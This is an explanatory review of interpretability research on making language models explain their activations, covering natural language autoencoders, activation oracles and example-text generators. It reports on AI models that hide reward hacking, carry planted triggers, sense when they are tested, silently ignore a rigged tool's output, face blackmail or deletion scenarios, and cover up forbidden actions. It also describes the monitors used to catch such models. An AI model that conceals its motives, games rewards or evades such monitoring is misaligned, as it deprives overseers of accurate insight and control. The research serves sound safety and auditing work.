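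The most relevant positive evidence comes from an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues regard as the best controlled of its kind. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between products such as refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes of a product, and the models saw only examples of the resulting choices. When asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute, the models gave reports that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. Further training on accurate reports raised this to 0.74 and 0.75 for new kinds of choice. It also improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into the models.

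These reports described the causes of the models' decisions, and the models could not have produced them from general knowledge of what people like in a refrigerator. But the models may have stored facts about their preferences during training and later recalled them, without examining any particular decision. A medical model might report that it tends to follow suggestions without being able to tell whether it had done so for a particular patient.

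Models that learn from interpretability tools also depend on the quality of those tools. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 descriptions that their judge had scored at zero. They attributed 43.5 percent of the failures to the reference descriptions and about 27 percent to real mistakes by the explainer model. In one case, the reference description linked a feature to technical terms for computation, but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The explainer model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts.

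A model can become more accurate than its training labels when their errors are scattered, but it will probably learn an error that a tool makes consistently. If researchers trained Haiku to describe its addition using attribution graphs, it would learn to report lookup tables for last digits. If the tool had produced those tables by splitting up a helix, Haiku's reports would repeat the mistake, and checking them against the tool would show perfect agreement.

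Training can also make correct labels out of date. Li and colleagues avoided this by leaving the original model unchanged and training a separate copy to describe it. A hospital that wanted the diagnostic model to explain itself would have to train the same parameters that produce the diagnoses. The model might then reach its diagnoses differently, while its explanations still described the old way. Li's possible remedies are to generate new labels continually, replace them from time to time, or keep the old ones and hope the model hasn't changed much. New labels would require repeating the experiments on the model's internals, which self-explanation was supposed to reduce.

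## Explanations generated from a model's activations

Training a diagnostic model to explain itself may change how it diagnoses. A verbalizer avoids this problem because it is a separate network. Its sentences can still be false, and how often they are depends partly on what its training rewards.

Researchers trained early verbalizers on questions whose answers they already knew. For example, they might ask a model to bring quantum mechanics into its next reply, take activations from the conversation, and train a second model to answer questions about them, such as how the assistant engages the user. Adam Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. Training them requires knowing the right answers in advance, which nobody does for questions such as why a model followed a user's suggestion.

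### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without an answer key. They train another network to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text, and treat an accurate rebuild as the sign of a good explanation. The two networks together form a natural language autoencoder. (An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it into a more restricted form, in this case a few short passages of English.) Training repeats four steps:

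1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record an activation h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the model, reads h in place of a word and writes an explanation z.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after the layer that h came from, reads z and outputs ĥ, its estimate of h.
4. The training program adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. It also adjusts the verbalizer, by reinforcement learning, so that explanations with small errors become more likely.

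Both networks learn to reduce the same quantity,

L = E[‖h − ĥ‖²]

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in h and those in ĥ, and E means the average over many activations and explanations. Since L is hard to interpret by itself, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and a reconstructor that learned nothing from the text would score 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

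The formula for L doesn't require z to be readable, or even to be about h. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers prevent this in two ways. Before the main training, they have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries, which already gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they add a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after learning the summaries, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

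These precautions seem to work. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the wording probably did not contain a hidden code. But the summaries also taught the verbalizer what sort of thing to write, and Claude had written them without seeing any activations. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and must have introduced some bias, which they did not study carefully.

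### What researchers have found with it

In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up on an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a line ending in "starving rabbit". They applied the verbalizer at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but it also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt.

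To find out whether the rabbit mattered, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and subtracted one result from the other to get a difference Δ. They then added this difference to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked roughly half the time. Some failed attempts produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", which suggests the edit pushed the model towards certain words without giving it a coherent new plan.

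The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the change might have promoted "mouse" whatever the original activation stood for. Another experiment addresses this problem better. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalised, leaving the words "odd" and "even" unchanged. When they steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they steered it with a random list of numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

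The verbalizer was more useful when nobody knew what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue, and long before the model wrote any Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in conversations that switched to four other languages. This led them to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in their original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

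That discovery doesn't depend on trusting the verbalizer, because the faulty examples exist whether or not its explanations were accurate. An activation oracle might have helped less, because the researchers would have had to ask it whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, which is a leading question.

The team also tried the method in an audit game, in which an auditor investigates a model with a hidden motive planted by researchers. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the invented study reported that reward models favored chocolate. To win, the auditor, an AI agent, had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited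 documented flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic, agents with the verbalizer won 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without the verbalizer won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is a large improvement on a very low rate, and unlike most tests of verbalizers, this test has a known right answer. But the verbalizer was a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had the invented study in its own parameters and could have described it without finding any trace of it in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept something like this, and describe the training as eliciting the model's "latent knowledge". Where the information came from may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what made the model add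 chocolate to a particular recipe.

The result also depended on the choice of layer. A verbalizer trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which were the key to the puzzle. When agents could search the documents from the model's early training, they did well without the verbalizer, and adding it gave them no further advantage.

### Identifying a state without saying what it does

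Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out an activation, not that the text accurately describes any of what the activation does in the model.

In their example, a verbalizer writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second characterises it by explaining what it is for. Suppose the reconstructor needs only the first part. Deleting the second part would then leave the reconstruction just as good. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words altered the reconstruction, whether or not the model was making such an estimate.

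An intervention would distinguish between these explanations. If the state makes the model soften bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter when it tells an applicant about a rejection. The explanation about social class predicts no such effect, and the one that only lists words makes no predictions.

A verbalizer's account of the medical model would have the same gap. Suppose the verbalizer wrote, "The user has suggested acid reflux, and the model is deferring to the user." The first half would identify the activation quite well, because any activation from that part of the conversation is likely to carry information about reflux and the user's message. The doctor needs to know whether the second half is true, but the reconstruction may hardly test it.

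Words that characterise a state can affect the reconstruction, as the edit from "rewarded" to "penalised" did. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that such words improve the score by moving the estimate in the right direction, whether or not they are true. They also doubt that the experiment revealed a belief about rewards. The difference between the two reconstructions contains the content of the edit, so the model may simply have responded as it would to an instruction saying that even numbers were penalised. On either reading, the evidence that the state mattered came from the model's answers after the researchers changed the state, not from the quality of the reconstruction.

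Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and that deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that this result doesn't answer the objection above, because a score based on closeness would produce the same order. True claims about a passage tend to be closest to what the activation carries, and unrelated claims farthest away. All of the claims were about the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it. The share of false claims also stayed roughly level during training, although it should have fallen if better reconstruction required more accurate text.

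### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, other researchers tested how much the explanations depend on the summaries that Claude writes at the start. They used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the instructions to Claude.

In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat this sentence, but the main training removed it from every explanation within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it gave the reconstructor no information, and it used up part of each explanation's 150-token limit. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into its descriptions, which should have been harder to remove. After 200 steps, only 0.6 percent of explanations mentioned Carthage.

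This partly answers Šekrst and Geld. If the claim about softening bad news contributed nothing to the reconstruction, training would tend to replace it with something more useful. But that pressure doesn't apply to a false claim that helps the reconstructor.

In the most revealing version, Claude was asked for false statements about each passage. The table compares this version with ordinary training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the verbalizer's claims were true of the text, giving partial credit.

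| Claude's summaries | FVE after the summaries | FVE at the end | True claims after the summaries | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems eventually reconstructed activations almost equally well, although 99.3 percent of what one of them wrote was "implausible". The researchers use this term for claims that misdescribe the text, even if a reader would find them convincing. The ordinary system also became less accurate during training.

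This happened partly because Claude didn't follow its instructions completely. Even when it invented everything else, it usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the end of the passage reached 0.67, so these words seem to account for most of the result. One test passage about strength training broke off in the middle of the word "exercise". Both verbalizers correctly reported the fragment "exer" and mentioned exercise routines, but the one trained on false summaries described the passage as a text about a book. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to use.

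The experiment used one small and rather old model, and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own configuration. Its ordinary verbalizer was also much less accurate than Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6, which was right in 64 percent of its claims about a passage's theme, 28 percent of those naming something or someone in it, and 24 percent of those giving a specific detail. So the results don't show that verbalizers for large models write almost nothing true, but they do suggest that the reconstruction score would be little help in detecting one that did. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder made many more true claims than the small model's but had a lower reconstruction score (0.61 against 0.70), although the two teams used different judges and texts.

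In Anthropic's figures, about three-quarters of the specific details were false, as were more than a third of the claims about the general theme. Most of the false claims were related to the passage. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a well-known royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. A reader could easily mistake such an error for evidence of what the model associated with the text.

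### Reading for themes and checking elsewhere

Anthropic advises reading explanations for their themes and seeking independent evidence before fully trusting them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens.

They followed this advice when investigating why Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's output. They had asked it to use a program to work out a sum whose answer was 491, but had rigged the program to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the sum, and they influenced the final answer more than the program's output did.

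The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. This is reasonable, but the graph confirmed only the part about arithmetic. Repeated references to deception would not have settled the matter either, because a verbalizer that learned a mistaken habit from Claude's summaries could repeat it at every token.

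According to Šekrst and Geld, the advice is sound for explanations of ordinary behaviour, which researchers can check in other ways, but that is where people need it least. Developers most want verbalizers for models that may be hiding something, and in those cases they may have nothing to check the explanations against.

The best example is a model's awareness that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted the model as aware if the explanation for at least one token suggested it was. By this measure, the model was aware of being tested on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to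 look more realistic.

Šekrst and Geld object that these changes show only that some state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state might represent artificial prompts or the format of a test without being a belief. This is hard to rule out because making a question look less like a test can also change its format and tone. One rewrite, for example, turned a formal chemistry problem with four labelled options into a chatty message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. The steering experiment is less open to this objection because the researchers derived the change from prompts that did or did not state that the model was being tested. But adding the topic of testing to a model's activations might lead the verbalizer to mention testing regardless of what the model believed.

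The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. The suspicion was missing even from the explanations of tokens right next to where the model wrote it. The absence of something from a verbalizer's explanations is therefore poor evidence that the model is unaware of it.

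Still, Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that no other check is available in these cases. Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is in a test, but researchers can suppress the state that the verbalizer describes that way and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, they have learned something important about the model, whether or not "belief" is the right word for the state. Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend such interventions.

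### Example texts that anyone can check

A verbalizer could avoid making false claims by not making any claims. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a model to write examples instead of descriptions. Given an activation, it writes a passage that would produce a similar activation in the original model. The reward is

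s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where v is the activation to be explained, x is the passage, and hₜ(x) is the activation that the original model computes at the t-th token of x. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated, and the formula takes the best match anywhere in the passage. No second network has to learn to read the text, because the score comes from running the original model. Anyone with access to that model can repeat the check.

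In one example, the original text was about a woman whose cart had a wheel that pulled to the left. She had given up fighting it by aisle six, but the text never said where she was. From an activation at the end of this text, the trained model wrote a new passage about a woman in a grocery store who had given up on finding the right aisle and let her cart drift.

The researchers used Qwen3.6-27B and compared their method with a natural language autoencoder and with a search through 10 million tokens of web text for the closest-matching passages. They first tested how well the texts reproduced activations, using a version of cosine similarity that leaves out what all activations share. A single generated passage scored 0.80 on average, compared with 0.60 for the best web passages and between 0.64 and 0.74 for the autoencoder's explanations. The generator's lead isn't surprising, because it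 had trained on nearly the same measure. The results below are more informative because they come from tasks it hadn't trained for.

| Task | Example texts | Autoencoder | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the concept behind a steering direction | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| Identifying the persona behind a steering direction | 83.7% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| Naming the unstated theme of a passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
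| Naming an unstated intermediate fact | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

A steering direction is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept or personality. On the first two tasks, the small differences between the example texts and the autoencoder could be due to chance. The autoencoder did better on the last two, where an output counted as a success if the right word appeared anywhere in it. Its explanations were about four times as long, which gave it more chances to include the word. When another model judged whether the outputs really named the theme, the gap on the theme task shrank enough that it could also be due to chance.

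The last task is similar to the Dallas question because the model has to use an intermediate fact that the prompt doesn't state. On this task, the descriptions were more informative than the examples, although only the examples can be fully checked.

The generated examples were also too similar to one another. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe features of Qwen3.6-27B from either the generated examples or web passages. Descriptions based on the generated examples matched only 38 percent of new passages in which the feature was active, compared with 71 percent for descriptions based on web passages. For 6.5 percent of features, none of 64 attempts produced a text that activated the feature. Such failures were common for features that respond to the position of text in a list or table, and very rare for features that respond to a topic.

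They also planted triggers in the model, either words such as "Norway" or three-digit codes, that made it output certain phrases. The generator received the list of numbers that detected the trigger. At best, 69 percent of its texts named the trigger word, but none named a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own method, since a model may hold information that it can't put into words. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that some features are hard for any method that reads one activation at a time, though they haven't tested whether verbalizers fail on the same ones.

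Running the original model on an example removes one source of error, because it checks whether the text matches the activation instead of relying on the generator to be right. But this tests only whether the text identifies the activation. A reader still has to work out what the examples have in common and what the activation does, and may get either wrong.

In one published example, a simulated AI assistant called Alex reads emails about a plan to wipe it at 5 pm. Given the activation at a colon in an email's time stamp, the generator wrote about "the threat of imminent deletion in order to survive". This explanation shows that the activation resembled one the model would compute while reading about an attempt to survive deletion. A model might compute a similar activation because it was planning to survive, because it had understood that the emails were about a threat to Alex, or because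 it expected the story to develop that way. Only an intervention could distinguish between these possibilities.

### Conditions for admitting an explanation as evidence

Šekrst and Geld want to keep natural language autoencoders, but they propose accepting an explanation as evidence only under three conditions, which they call independence, reference and stakes.

An independent check must be able to refute the explanation, and the verbalizer's training must not have been able to adapt to it. One suggestion is to test a sample of the claims about what internal states do, and give each claim credit in proportion to its correct predictions. Researchers could use the reconstructor to help with this. For example, they could edit the claim that the model is softening bad news and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and they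 would mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and observe how it delivers bad news.

This is the most important of the three conditions, but the proposed test needs a control. Steering a model with the difference between "rabbit" and "mouse" may make it mention mice even at a token where it wasn't planning a rhyme. If the same change worked equally well at unrelated tokens, that would show that the reconstructor can translate words into steering directions, not that the verbalizer had read the activation correctly. *VERS* (2026) uses a related control on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, comparing a steering direction built by editing explanations with one built from activations without any text. If the direction built without text worked just as well, there would be no reason to attribute the effect to the wording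 of the explanations.

A failed test can also be hard to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6's activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the autoencoder was trained at the layer in which earlier research had located the planning. A researcher who had tried only the replacement on Opus 4.6 might have rejected an explanation that the steering test supported. Checking an explanation independently therefore takes more than one simple test, which reduces the saving in effort that makes verbalizers attractive.

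The reference condition requires an explanation to be both caused by the state it describes and about that state. An activation helps cause the verbalizer's sentence, but so do the fixed prompt, Claude's summaries and the penalty on changes of style. Šekrst and Geld want developers to report identifying claims separately from characterising claims, so that readers can see which ones the reconstruction score supports. This would be better than a fluent paragraph that mixes the two.

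However, the division is not always clear. The explanation of the couplet suggested that the next line would probably end in "rabbit". These words identify the activation, since they specify which word it carries information about, but they also imply that the model has a plan, so someone would have to decide how to classify them. Reporting a claim separately doesn't make it more likely to be about the state, so the reference condition mostly helps readers see which claims still need an independent test.

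Under the stakes condition, a claim needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A researcher looking for ideas might need only the verbalizer's error rate and the separate lists of claims. In an audit of a model that may be deceptive, auditors should use an intervention to confirm any claim about what a state does before they record it. This condition is sensible, and it matches how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their most important findings.

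It is less clear which error rate to apply. Šekrst and Geld propose treating the rate for checkable claims as the minimum for all other claims. For Opus 4.6, that minimum would be 36 percent based on themes and 76 percent based on details. A statement that the model is deferring to the user resembles a theme more than a detail, but it concerns the model's processing, and nobody has measured the error rate for such claims. Šekrst and Geld concede that a verbalizer may not make things up about processing as often as it does in checkable claims. The published rates are a reason for caution, but estimating the error rate for claims about processing requires testing those claims.

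The computation required also limits how widely developers can apply these conditions. The verbalizer generates around 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An investigator has to choose which tokens to cover, and then which of the resulting claims to test.

Developers have begun to use such explanations anyway, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on the long-term goal of fully explaining how networks work, but now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team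 also investigates incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in everyday use now rely on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. False alarms waste investigators' time. A greater danger, which Šekrst and Geld also point out, is that a regulator might take the absence of alarming text as proof that a model has no hidden problems.
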